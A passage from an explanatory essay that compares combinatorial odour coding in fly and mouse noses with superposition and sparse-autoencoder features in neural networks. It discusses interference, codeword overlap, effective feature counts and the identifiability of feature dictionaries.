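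For the real models, they fitted the error with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/N^a, using a separate constant for each combination of model family and test text. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's 1. The match is suggestive, but wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters, so the fit can't show that width alone is responsible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers' processing must also contribute to the error, and expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues add that the overlap measurements cover only the output matrix and don't identify what drives the error in the rest of the network.

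The output matrix is also an easy case. Only one token comes next, so the matrix has to represent little more than one token at a time, although several may be plausible. The features in a middle layer, by contrast, have to be readable at the same time.

For those features, the available measurements concern the directions in the autoencoders' dictionaries. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) examined the largest overlap between any two entries in a dictionary. They used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard theorem about high-dimensional space, to derive a limit that a dictionary should be able to meet: √(20 ln M/N) for M entries in N dimensions. For 24,576 entries in 768 dimensions, the limit is 0.51. Existing dictionaries often exceeded their limits, which the researchers took as a sign that the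 dictionaries are unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong to me. The largest overlap comes from a single pair out of about 300 million, and it makes sense for two entries for closely related concepts to point in similar directions. But the result does show that the directions are not random, because the largest overlap among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions would be only a little over 0.2. At least some learned directions must be clustered, and the theorems for random codes do not describe how well a network can distinguish features within a cluster.

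### Counting effective features

A dictionary entry that is active once in a million tokens counts as much towards M as one that is active all the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that gives more weight to the features a network uses most. They add up each entry's activation strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives a share p_i. The number of effective features is

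F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. The ratio F/N then measures superposition, with values above 1 meaning that the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

In 100 toy models with a known arrangement of features, the count of effective features from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of packing. The researchers then applied the method to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. About 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point in one of its early layers. The paper gives the number of effective features in that layer as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or roughly 10 to 20 per dimension.

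Bereska and colleagues found that small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence did not use superposition, even when their activations were squeezed into fewer dimensions. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. Reducing the dimensions below those numbers made the networks fail, and F/N never rose above 1. The researchers think this is because these tasks use most of their features on every input. If so, the result is good evidence for the theory's central condition, that features can share dimensions only if few of them are active at once.

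The absolute value of F is less reliable. In another test, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter, and they recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way. F also contains no information about feature directions, so it can show that features must overlap but not by how much.

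### Feature channel coding

The measurements above concern directions and do not show which neurons each feature uses. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, looks directly in a network's weights for the set of neurons that encodes each feature. They call this scheme feature channel coding. Like a glomerular code, it gives each item its own set of channels, and the sets can overlap.

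The simplest version computes whether two inputs, x_3 and x_6, are both on. The network connects both inputs to the same small set of neurons, each of which computes ReLU(x_3 + x_6 − 1). This is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The set of neurons is the code for the pair. Other pairs have their own sets, which may overlap. Using several neurons for each pair makes an accidental signal in any one neuron less harmful.

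Adler and Shavit had designed this scheme by hand in 2024. To test whether training would find it, the team trained a network with 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The output had to be on if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were on. In the trained network, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights to the neurons that push the output towards "on". For example, inputs 3 and 11 shared positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and inputs 9 and 13 shared positive weights to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14.

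Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four different pairs, so its response alone can't identify a pair. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, share only two of the neurons that push the output towards "on", whereas inputs 3 and 11 share six. Other neurons push the output towards "off" when they detect an incomplete pair. The team could work out the pairs from the weights alone by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. With enough training data, this almost always recovered the entire formula.

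### A scaling law from codeword size

In a harder version of the task, networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons had to detect between 2 and 64 groups of four inputs. Half of the training examples had all four inputs of a group on, and the other half had only three on. A neuron belonged to a group's code if it pushed the output towards "on" and had positive weights from all four inputs.

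Let L be the number of inputs and M the number of groups. About half of the N neurons push towards "on", and about half of the weights into each of those are positive. If all the weights were positive, a neuron could not distinguish four inputs from one group from four inputs from different groups. That leaves NL/4 usable weights. Each neuron in a group's code uses four of them, so the average codeword size is at most about

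w = NL/(16M).

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 groups, the limit is 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly 2. With 64 neurons and only 4 groups, the limit is 32, but the networks used about 14, which was enough.

Errors began when the average codeword fell below 1.5 to 2 neurons, at which point some groups had no code. The networks learned no other method. This explains why larger networks did better. With 64 groups, the limit on w rises from half a neuron at N = 16 to 4 neurons at N = 128, and the error fell as the codes became more common.

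This explains a scaling law more completely than overlaps in language models do, because it identifies the structure that runs out of room. But these networks have one hidden layer and compute simple logical formulas. They also don't reach real superposition, as the paper acknowledges, because errors begin when there are about as many groups as neurons. This follows from the formula, since with 32 inputs, w falls to 2 when M equals N. If the number of inputs grew with the number of neurons, the formula would let M grow as N², but the team did not test this.

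Each codeword in these networks represents a combination of inputs, whereas a glomerular codeword represents an odorant. Inputs 3 and 11 share a codeword only because the task requires the network to detect them together.

The network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. It resembles the nose more closely, because each input feature has its own codeword of five to seven neurons. To test whether the codeword identifies the feature, the researchers took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the second feature. They also replaced the learned codewords with designed ones. With the best designs, which had small overlaps and used every neuron equally often, the error was about 12%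 higher than the trained network's. It was 36% higher when the overlaps were small but the neurons were used unevenly, and 67% to 90% higher when the designs made no effort to reduce overlaps. Which neurons a feature uses therefore seems to matter less than keeping the overlaps small.

### On/off or graded

A feature can vary in strength even when its codeword is on/off. In the 100-function network, the weights from a feature to the neurons fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other just below zero, so each neuron is clearly either in the codeword or not. The feature can take any value between −1 and 1, and the network has to output the positive values. The set of neurons that respond identifies the feature, and the strength of their response gives its value.

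There is little evidence that language models have on/off features. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which JumpReLU autoencoders, where a feature is either off or above a threshold, did slightly better than several alternatives. This could mean that real features have a gap between off and on, or that the threshold removes interference, which would help even if features took every possible strength.

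A stricter test would use a dictionary whose entries are either on or off, with no strengths, which is the approach named in the title of *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025). This dictionary should need no more entries than an ordinary one if features are on or off, but if they are graded, it would need several entries along the same direction to represent different strengths. For example, four entries with lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 could represent 16 levels.

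Some concepts do not fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which some concepts span several dimensions and some quantities vary along curved surfaces or lines, though nobody knows how common these are. If a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, it needs two dimensions, and no single direction gives the day. A sparse autoencoder could still approximate the circle with seven directions, one for each day, or with 24 if the circle represented the hour. For a quantity that varies continuously, the number of entries depends on how finely the dictionary divides it, so M has no definite value.

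A model with ordinary features can also produce a circle. Prieto and colleagues trained toy models on features that tend to occur together, and the feature directions formed clusters and rings similar to those reported in language models. Each feature still had one direction, and the rings came from the pattern of correlations between features.

An odorant's codeword changes with its concentration, so the pattern follows a curve through the space of possible responses as the odour gets stronger. In this respect, an odorant is more like the quantities that language models represent along curves than like a feature with its own direction.

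## Where the overlaps come from: chemistry and training

The capacity theorems mostly assume random codewords, but chemistry determines the codewords in a nose, and training determines them in a network. Similar molecules tend to bind the same receptors, and features that occur together in the training data often get related directions. Both tendencies change how many items a code can separate.

### What a receptor binds

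An odorant receptor has a pocket that small molecules can enter. The better a molecule fits the pocket and the more strongly the lining attracts it, the longer it stays. While it is there, it can change the receptor's shape and so activate the neuron.

*The structural basis of odorant recognition in insect olfactory receptors* (del Mármol, Yedlin and Ruta, 2021) describes the structure of a receptor from the jumping bristletail, a wingless insect, based on electron microscopy of frozen samples. Four copies of the protein form a channel that opens when an odorant binds. Two quite different molecules, eugenol and the insect repellent DEET, bound in the same simply shaped pocket, held by many weak contacts between water-repelling surfaces. Since no single contact has to be exact, many molecules of about the right size can bind.

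*The molecular basis of sugar detection by an insect taste receptor* compares this pocket with the one in a receptor for fructose. The two receptors bind very different molecules at similar sites. Fructose binds nearer the channel and is partly exposed to the water outside, while eugenol sits in an enclosed cavity, which odorants may have to reach through the fatty membrane. According to *The chemosensory world of mosquitoes*, insect odorant receptors share key features of the binding site across subfamilies, so the bristletail's pocket is probably a fair guide to a fly's. It is a poorer guide to the receptors of mammals, which belong to a different protein family.

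In either case, molecules with similar structures tend to get similar codewords. Suppose a receptor's pocket binds an alcohol with six carbon atoms. An alcohol with seven has the same chemical group at its end and almost the same shape, so it will probably bind too, though perhaps less tightly. The same reasoning applies to every receptor that binds the first alcohol, so the two alcohols probably bind many of the same receptors.

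An animal cannot remove these overlaps by learning, because only mutations can change what a receptor binds. *Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* points out that a receptor probably cannot change its sensitivity to one odorant without changing its sensitivity to others. New receptor types usually start as duplicates of old ones. At first, a duplicate binds exactly what the original binds, so it adds a channel but no information. Receptor genes evolve unusually fast. A mouse can also change, within hours, how much of each receptor it makes, but this changes the strength of a channel and not what it responds to.

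### How similar the codewords are

Si and colleagues tested 34 odorants on the 21 olfactory neurons of the fly larva. The alcohol 1-pentanol activated one neuron at low concentrations and four more at higher concentrations. Other long-chain alcohols activated most of the same neurons. The neurons' preferences ranged from long-chain alcohols to aromatic molecules, which contain a flat ring of atoms.

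The team measured the overlap with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that best reproduce a table of responses. Three patterns accounted for 60% of the variation across all odorants and concentrations. If the 21 neurons had varied independently and equally, any three patterns would have accounted for 14%.

The team then looked for a chemical explanation of the main pattern in the neurons' sensitivities. One measure of molecular shape, which is high for long chains and low for flat rings, had a correlation of −0.8 with this pattern. The team concludes in the paper's summary that a single geometrical property accounts for much of the receptors' sensitivity. This somewhat overstates the result, because a correlation of −0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in one pattern, not in the whole table. The team also picked the best measure from a long list, which makes a high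 correlation more likely by chance.

In the mouse, the overlap depends heavily on concentration. At the very low concentrations that Burton and colleagues used, the main pattern accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation, and it took 54 to 67 patterns to reach 90%. They cite an earlier study at much higher concentrations in which 21 patterns were enough, even though it covered 871 glomeruli. For the same 31 odorants, the effective number of independent patterns was about 13 at low concentrations and 5 at concentrations about 1,000 times higher, though the older recordings were less sensitive. In the fly larva, too, each long-chain alcohol activated a different neuron at low concentrations and much the same group of neurons at high ones. Random codewords are therefore a better approximation for faint odours than for strong ones.

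However, different odorants can share a codeword even at low concentrations. At about 10 picomolar, methyl tiglate strongly activated one glomerulus in the part of the bulb that Burton's team could see. Ethyl, isopropyl and hexyl tiglate also each activated only that glomerulus, so the four codewords were identical as on/off patterns in that part of the bulb. Glomeruli out of view may distinguish them, but tiglates also masked one another in Rokni and colleagues' mixture experiment.

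Chemical similarity is only a rough guide to which odorants share a glomerulus. Burton and colleagues ranked odorants by their similarity to the one that activated a glomerulus at the lowest concentration. The median score for this ranking was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, across 19 glomeruli that they could identify in every animal. A list of 42 simple structural features, such as rings and chain lengths, predicted shared glomeruli better than a set of 1,377 chemical measurements. But many glomeruli responded strongly to one molecule and not at all to a close relative.

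### Fewer separable odours, easier generalisation

Correlations between codewords can reduce a code's capacity. Suppose a nose has 20 on/off channels and every odorant activates three of them. If any three channels can form a codeword, there are 1,140 codewords. There are fewer if chemistry divides the odorants into families and each family can activate only its own group of channels.

| Channels open to each family | Possible codewords | Channels shared by two odorants in a family, on average | Channels shared by odorants in different families |
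| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 (no families) | 1,140 | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| 10 (two families) | 240 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 (four families) | 40 | 1.8 | 0 |

With four families, the nose loses more than 96% of its codewords, but the animal can more easily apply what it has learned to new odorants. Suppose the animal learns that one odorant means food, using a neuron that adds up that odorant's three channels. An unfamiliar odorant from the same family excites this neuron 60% as strongly on average, and an odorant from another family does not excite it at all. Without families, an unfamiliar odorant excites it about 15% as strongly on average, so the animal learns nothing about which new odorants resemble food.

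Families of correlated codewords also concentrate identification errors in mixtures of related odorants. Suppose the nose has to recognise 40 odorants and the channels follow the OR rule. With four families, two odorants from the same family switch on at least four of its five channels, which makes four absent odorants look present on average. Two odorants from different families cause no false positives. If the 40 codewords were instead chosen at random from the 1,140, any two odorants would cause about half a false positive on average.

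Noise is another reason for confusion between relatives. Zwicker gives a formula for the probability that two odours produce different codewords when each codeword consists of the p glomeruli that respond first:

1 − (1 − d/(2p))^p,

where d is the average number of glomeruli that are in one codeword but not the other. With p = 4 and 50 glomeruli, unrelated odours (d = 7.4) are almost certain to differ. If the odours are so alike that d is only 2, the probability falls to 68%. Zwicker used the formula for mixtures that share components, and the model's sensitivities were random, so it contained no similar molecules. But receptors that respond alike would reduce d in the same way.

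### Models without the chemical constraint

Chemistry explains why similar alcohols share receptors, but it may not be needed to explain other features of the code. Researchers can test this with models that leave chemistry out. If a feature of real noses also appears in such a model, that feature can arise without chemistry.

*Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing* models a nose that transmits as much information as possible. Each receptor can have any positive sensitivity to each odorant, independently of its sensitivity to other odorants. In the model, a natural odour typically contains about 10 odorants, most odorants are rare, and concentrations vary widely.

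Like real receptors, the optimised ones were broadly tuned. With 21 receptors, the number in the fly larva, their sensitivities also covered about six orders of magnitude, as they do in the animal. Most odorants activated several receptors with different sensitivities, which is useful because a single receptor responds over only about two orders of magnitude of concentration.

When the researchers kept the number of odorants at 1,000 and added more receptors, a few specialists appeared, though never more than 27 in the main analysis. They counted a receptor as a specialist if it was at least 100 times as sensitive to one odorant as to 99% of the others. The optimisation raised each specialist's sensitivity to one odorant and left the rest at ordinary levels, so specialists could still help to detect other odorants.

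The researchers next optimised which receptors each neuron carried in the model. With the larva's numbers, each neuron ended up with one receptor type. With 60 receptors, as in the adult fly, neurons often carried a few types. The optimised receptors had become so similar that mixing them lost little information. When the researchers shuffled the sensitivities to remove the similarity, each neuron again carried one receptor type under almost all conditions. In the optimised model, neurons with the same receptor also connected to the same glomerulus, which averages out their noise.

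The optimised receptors became similar because a few odorants were much more common than the rest, and almost every receptor ended up sensitive to those. When all odorants were equally common, most of the similarity disappeared. An ideal nose would therefore have correlated channels too, but the correlations would come from how often odorants occur. According to the study, the model leaves out the constraint of molecular shape, and real receptors are probably less finely tuned as a result.

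We cannot use the model to work out how broadly receptors respond in nature, because it uses only the ratio of sensitivity to concentration. If natural odours are as faint as Burton and colleagues suggest, much of the breadth that laboratories measure may never matter to the animal. But turbulent air can deliver short bursts of high concentration.

In 2021, Wang and colleagues trained a whole artificial olfactory system to classify odours. According to *Convergent motifs*, each odour belonged to the class of the prototype it matched, and the training placed no biological constraints on the wiring. After training, most neurons had a single receptor type, and glomeruli had formed. Wang and colleagues assumed that receptors were active independently of one another and that all levels of activity were equally likely.

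Those inputs contained no chemistry, so glomeruli do not depend on how receptors bind odorants. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show which codewords overlap. Together, the two models weaken the case that chemistry explains the broad tuning and the wiring, but neither gives another explanation for why two similar alcohols activate the same neurons.

### Disorder and two kinds of similarity

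*Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* argues that a nose works best if its receptors bind odorants in a disordered way. The paper uses measured responses of 24 types of fly neuron to 110 odorants and assumes that the responses to a mixture's components add up. From these summed responses, sparse optimisation almost perfectly recovered the components of 67% of the roughly 100 million possible mixtures of up to five odorants.

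Randomly scrambling the table of responses made no difference to the decoding. An array of receptors with fully random responses did only slightly better, while one in which each receptor responded to just five odorants did much worse. The correlations in real fly responses therefore seem to impair decoding very little when the components of a mixture are chosen at random. The test did not use mixtures of chemically similar odorants, and the small example above suggests that the correlations would impair decoding more for those.

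The paper also tested how well the code preserves similarity. For many pairs of mixtures, the researchers compared the distance between the lists of components with the distance between the receptor responses. In an ideal code, the ratio of these distances would be the same for every pair. There were too few real receptors for a reliable test, so they generated a larger artificial set with similar statistics. Adding structure to the responses made the ratios more variable, so disordered binding preserved similarity better.

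This result is compatible with the claim that chemical order helps an animal to generalise, because "similar" means different things in the two arguments. In the paper, two mixtures are similar if they share components, so any two single odorants at the same concentration are equally far apart, at a distance of √2, whether they are two alcohols or an alcohol and a pyrazine. If the codewords of the two alcohols have length one and a dot product of 0.5, the distance between the responses is 1. By the paper's measure, this is a distortion of 29%, but the shorter distance is what lets the animal treat a new alcohol like a familiar one.

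Disorder is therefore better for recognising that two mixtures share ingredients, while chemical order is better for recognising that two ingredients are related. An animal probably needs both abilities. The measured fly responses lie between these extremes, and the paper describes them as noticeably structured.

The fly's brain may also replace chemical similarity between odours with similarity based on their natural sources. *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* (2023) compared the fly's odour patterns in its sensory neurons and in the mushroom body, a region two steps further on where flies form associations. In the sensory neurons, the similarity between two odours' patterns matched their chemical similarity better than it matched how often they come from the same natural sources, while in the mushroom body it matched shared sources better.

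The patterns in the mushroom body were similar across flies, which suggests that flies inherit this arrangement rather than learn it. The patterns also differed significantly from those produced by random wiring, which the disorder theory relies on at this stage. Evolution cannot easily separate two molecules that fit the same pocket, but it can apparently rearrange their representations later in olfactory processing.

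### How training arranges related features

Training can give any feature any direction, so physical resemblance never forces two unrelated features to overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that, in a toy model, features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. If there is less room, they lie close together, and if there is very little, they merge into one direction. Features that rarely occur together are more likely to get opposing directions, since interference between them does little harm.

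Suppose two features always occur together, each with strength 1, and a single dimension has to hold both. If each has a direction of length 0.71, the dimension has a value of 1.41 when both are active, and each feature's readout is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The feature itself contributes half of this, and interference from the other feature makes up the rest. But if one feature ever appeared alone, both would read 0.5, and the decoder could not tell which was present.

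Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In general, if the strengths of all M features vary in only N independent ways, an N-dimensional layer can reconstruct them all without error. The interference in the readout of feature i is then

(1 − |a_i|²) s_i,

which is in proportion to the feature's own strength. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to N. With independent features, each direction needs a length of about one, and the total is about M. Many networks use weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and this penalty favours the smaller total.

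To see whether networks use this arrangement with realistic data, the team trained small ones on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Each of the 10,000 input features recorded whether a particular word was present. The network had to compress the input into fewer dimensions and rebuild it with a ReLU, as in the 2022 toy models. The features and their correlations are known in advance, unlike those in a language model.

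When the network had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs with December and February more often than with August. The same circle appeared when the team analysed the word lists without a network. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

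When the network was given the word "Beatles" alone, it recovered almost nothing. Across real passages, though, it explained more than half of the variance for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames, because the presence of each word strengthened the reconstruction of the others. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than when it appeared alone. In most passages without "Beatles", a negative bias kept the related words from producing it falsely.

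Words differ in how they share dimensions. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the ReLU to remove interference. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the vectors for the months became perpendicular before those for the Roman numerals did. They do not have a full theory of when each arrangement occurs, and their network only rebuilds lists of words.

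A network can also form such shapes because its task requires them, placing two items close together even if they never occur together. The team trained another network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations between cities to learn. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because subtracting coordinates makes the task easy. When the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions and kept everything else, it fell to 22%.

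### How close trained codes come to the minimum overlap

If training only had to keep interference low, it would spread the feature directions as evenly as possible. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how far trained codes are from the lowest possible average interference. They calculated a quantity called leverage for each feature,

h_i = a_iᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹a_i,

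which is roughly the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. The leverages always add up to N. If a linear readout returns feature i at full strength, the squared interference from all the other features adds up to at least 1/h_i − 1. The average interference, divided by the lowest average that any code of the same size could have, is therefore

R = N/(M(M − N)) × (Σ 1/h_i − M).

The ratio R is lowest, at 1, when all features are equally crowded. This happens when three features are spread evenly over two dimensions, giving each a leverage of 2/3. If one feature has a dimension to itself and the other two share a single direction, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and R is 1.33.

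Random codes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a low ratio is not evidence of careful packing. The same is true of the low overlaps in language models' output matrices. Borobia and colleagues then analysed 40 published sets of directions from trained models, most of them dictionaries from sparse autoencoders. All 40 had higher ratios than random codes of the same size, ranging from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Even the highest ratio means only about 20% more squared interference than in random codes, which makes the typical interference about 10% larger.

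To check whether the autoencoders themselves had produced the excess, the researchers trained autoencoders in the same way on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The ratios fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all ten layers they compared. Most of the excess therefore reflects what the trained model had learned.

The trained dictionaries also did worse than random codes by a stricter standard. This standard measures how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold can no longer reliably detect every feature. The trained dictionaries reached that limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random codes did. The limit describes the worst case, so such failures need not be common on real text.

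However, R is not a good test of whether related features have similar directions. Suppose four features in two dimensions form two pairs with identical directions within each pair. Every leverage is 1/2, so R equals 1, even though no decoder can tell the members of a pair apart. Spreading the four directions evenly would give the same average interference. The measurements show that trained models crowd some features more than others, but not that correlations cause this. The large overlaps that Lee and colleagues found between individual directions are better evidence of clustering.

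The measure of error used in training can matter far more than the data. Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks on an artificial task. R was between about 19 and 32 when training minimised the squared error, but 1.0002 when it minimised the fourth power of the error. This fits the earlier experiment in which a network trained on the squared error left out half of its functions, because leaving out a feature is the most extreme form of crowding.

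### Which assumptions fail

Overlaps between codewords depend on chemistry in noses, and on the statistics of the data and the demands of the task in networks. Random codewords are therefore the wrong model for both systems, especially for noses at high odour concentrations. The average overlap can be almost the same as in a random code, but a few pairs of items overlap far more than they would by chance, and these are often the pairs that are most important for a decoder to separate.

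Vompa's guarantee also requires that which features are active is unrelated to their directions. Training breaks this condition because it sets directions according to which features occur together. In a nose, the condition fails whenever a natural source gives off several molecules of the same chemical family. But molecules of the same family do not always share a source. If they did, there would be no benefit in the fly's mushroom body grouping odours differently from the way its sensory neurons do.

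The systems differ most in how codewords and decoders come to fit each other. Training adjusts a network's feature directions and the weights that read them at the same time, and in the toy models the same weights serve as both. If a decoder confuses two features, training can move their directions apart. An animal that confuses two odours can only change its decoder, as the mice did when they practised on mixtures. Evolution can change the codewords, but it takes many generations and affects many odorants at once.

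An animal with a better decoder can separate similar odours, but the result is noisier. Suppose two codewords have length one and a dot product of 0.9. A linear readout can cancel the second odorant completely and still read the first at full strength, but it must rely on the small difference between them. Noise in the channels then affects the readout about 2.3 times as much as it would with perpendicular codewords. A network can avoid this extra noise by moving the directions apart, if it has room.

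The advantage of a trained code depends on the data staying the same. A network that has learned to identify "Beatles" from the surrounding words does badly when the word appears alone. Odour receptors bind the same molecules regardless of what usually accompanies them, so an unusual combination of odorants is no harder to identify than a common one, and may be easier if its components are chemically unrelated.

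## Finding the items when nobody has a list of them

Chemistry restricts the codewords a nose can have, but it also lets researchers measure them one at a time. An experimenter presents one pure odorant and records how strongly each channel responds, and these responses form one column of the matrix A. The fly data in *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* come from such measurements, so the researchers could check a decoder's output against the known contents of each simulated mixture.

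Nobody can do this with a language model. A French text also has a subject, a tone and a grammatical structure, so no input activates only "French". Subtracting one set of activations from another can sometimes approximately isolate a property. Klindt and colleagues subtracted a vision network's activations for a ball from those for a pink ball, then added the difference to the activations for an elephant. The result was close to the activations for a pink elephant, so the difference was roughly the direction for "pink". But this only works for a property that somebody has already thought of. For other properties, researchers have only the activations x, and must infer both the directions in A and the strengths in s.

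### How a fly reads its glomeruli

A fly has no list of odorants to work from either. According to *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017), the fly's 50 types of channel feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell adds up the input from about six glomeruli, chosen more or less at random. A single large inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%. The 100 or so cells still active form what the paper calls the odour's tag. An earlier step evens out the total activity, so the tag depends on the kind of odour and not on its strength.

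There are almost 16 million ways to choose six glomeruli out of 50, so cells rarely share the same set of inputs. If two odours produce similar patterns in the glomeruli, most cells receive similar totals and the two tags overlap heavily, whereas two tags chosen at random would share only about five cells. A fly that learns to avoid one odour will therefore tend to avoid similar odours too.

Computer scientists use a related method, locality-sensitive hashing, to search large databases for similar items. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the fly's version on 10,000 images. Tags made from each image's four strongest units scored 32.4% on a measure of how well they identified the image's closest matches, while tags made from the same four randomly chosen units for every image scored 17.7%. The identity of the strongest units therefore carries much of the information about similarity, so the inhibition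 that selects them does more than save energy.

The wiring is not completely random. The review *Drosophila olfaction* describes early single-cell surveys that supported random input, and a later, more complete map in which channels for food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance. Still, *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports randomised input in all three fly species it compared.

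The number of Kenyon cells also varies. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* counts 2,597 and 2,580 in the two halves of one fly's brain, but 1,917 in the half that researchers had mapped in another fly. If each cell stood for a different odorant, the second fly would lack cells for hundreds of odorants that the first fly could represent.

Kenyon cells probably don't represent odorants. In the *Disorder* paper's simulation, each cell received input from eight random glomeruli, and 15% of the cells were active. The simulation used 230 mixtures of 25 components each, randomly labelled attractive or aversive. A linear classifier could learn these labels almost perfectly from any 150 Kenyon cells, but did badly with the receptor responses. The paper found no evidence that the cells directly represent which odorants are present. Zhang and Sharpee's decoder, which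 has one readout neuron for each odorant, is therefore a better guide to what can be decoded from the glomeruli than to what the fly does.

Learning takes place one step later. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* explains that an odour acquires meaning when the connections from the Kenyon cells it activates to the mushroom body's output neurons change in strength. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) report in *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies* that arbitrary patterns of input, not just those from real odours, can serve as learned cues.

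### Where the likeness to an autoencoder ends

TopK, a common kind of sparse autoencoder, works in much the same way. It computes a reading for each entry in its dictionary, keeps the k strongest and sets the rest to zero. Both systems expand their input channels into many more units, by a factor of 40 in the fly and typically 32 in recent autoencoders. The autoencoder uses a smaller share of its units at a time, about 0.2% (160 of 73,728) compared with the fly's 5%.

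The fly's input connections are largely random, and the tag is useful as long as different odours get different tags and similar odours get similar ones. Thousands of random expansions would therefore serve the fly equally well. An autoencoder learns both how to read its input and how to rebuild it, and researchers want each unit to be one of the features the model itself uses. This requirement is much stricter, because at most one dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, can be the list of those features.

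Because of this difference, disagreement between two copies matters less for flies than for autoencoders. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, point out that Kenyon cells respond differently in different flies. The output neurons still respond alike, even without learning, because each pools input from many Kenyon cells, so differences between individual cells do little harm. But if two autoencoders trained on the same model have different units, at least one has failed to find the model's features.

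### When the data fix the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents two features with perpendicular directions. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations fall on two lines, which are the feature directions. If both are always active, with independent strengths that follow the same bell curve around zero, the activations form a round cloud. Every pair of perpendicular directions then fits equally well, and more data will not narrow the choice.

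The same problem arises in any number of dimensions, because for any invertible matrix R,

As = (AR)(R⁻¹s).

The new directions AR and the new strengths R⁻¹s reproduce the activations exactly. Sparsity usually rules them out, because if s has only a few nonzero entries, R⁻¹s will generally have many more, unless R just reorders or rescales the features.

Klindt and colleagues argue that a network trained to classify its inputs learns the underlying features up to a linear transformation, provided that every feature matters for the task and the activations preserve all of them. Sparse coding can then undo the transformation, leaving only the order of the features unknown. They acknowledge that it is controversial to assume the data come from a definite set of underlying features. Since the true features are unknown, researchers can only judge success indirectly, for example by how easily people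 can interpret the results.

Some ambiguities remain even when the features are sparse. If two features always occur together in fixed proportion, no amount of data can separate them. Ambiguity can also arise from a weaker dependence, where one feature occurs only with another. Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is, and their directions are d and a. A text about a dog, with both features at strength 1, gives a + d. A second dictionary could keep a for "animal" but use d − a for "dog". It would represent the same text as 2a + (d − a), also with two active entries, and would represent texts about other animals exactly as before.

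A text about a dog that is not an animal would settle the matter, but none exists. Chemists never face this problem with odorants, because they can put two molecules in separate bottles even if the two always occur together in nature.

### A theorem about atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out what would follow if a model did have a definite list of features. Their first theorem makes three assumptions:

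- The activations are exactly x = As, where no strength is negative and at most k are nonzero.
- The directions keep sparse lists apart. For some fixed positive γ, every list v with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies |Av| ≥ γ|v|.
- Every combination of k features occurs, with strengths varied enough that they do not all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional slices.

By the theorem, any other dictionary that also describes the activations exactly and gives different activations for different sparse lists must allow at least k active entries per input. If it has M entries and the same limit k, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M entries, some inputs need at least 2k active entries.

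Blended entries are inefficient for inputs that contain only part of the blend. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "French recipe" instead of separate entries for "French" and "recipe". A French recipe then takes one entry instead of two. But an English recipe takes two, "French recipe" and another to cancel the French part, when "recipe" alone would have been enough.

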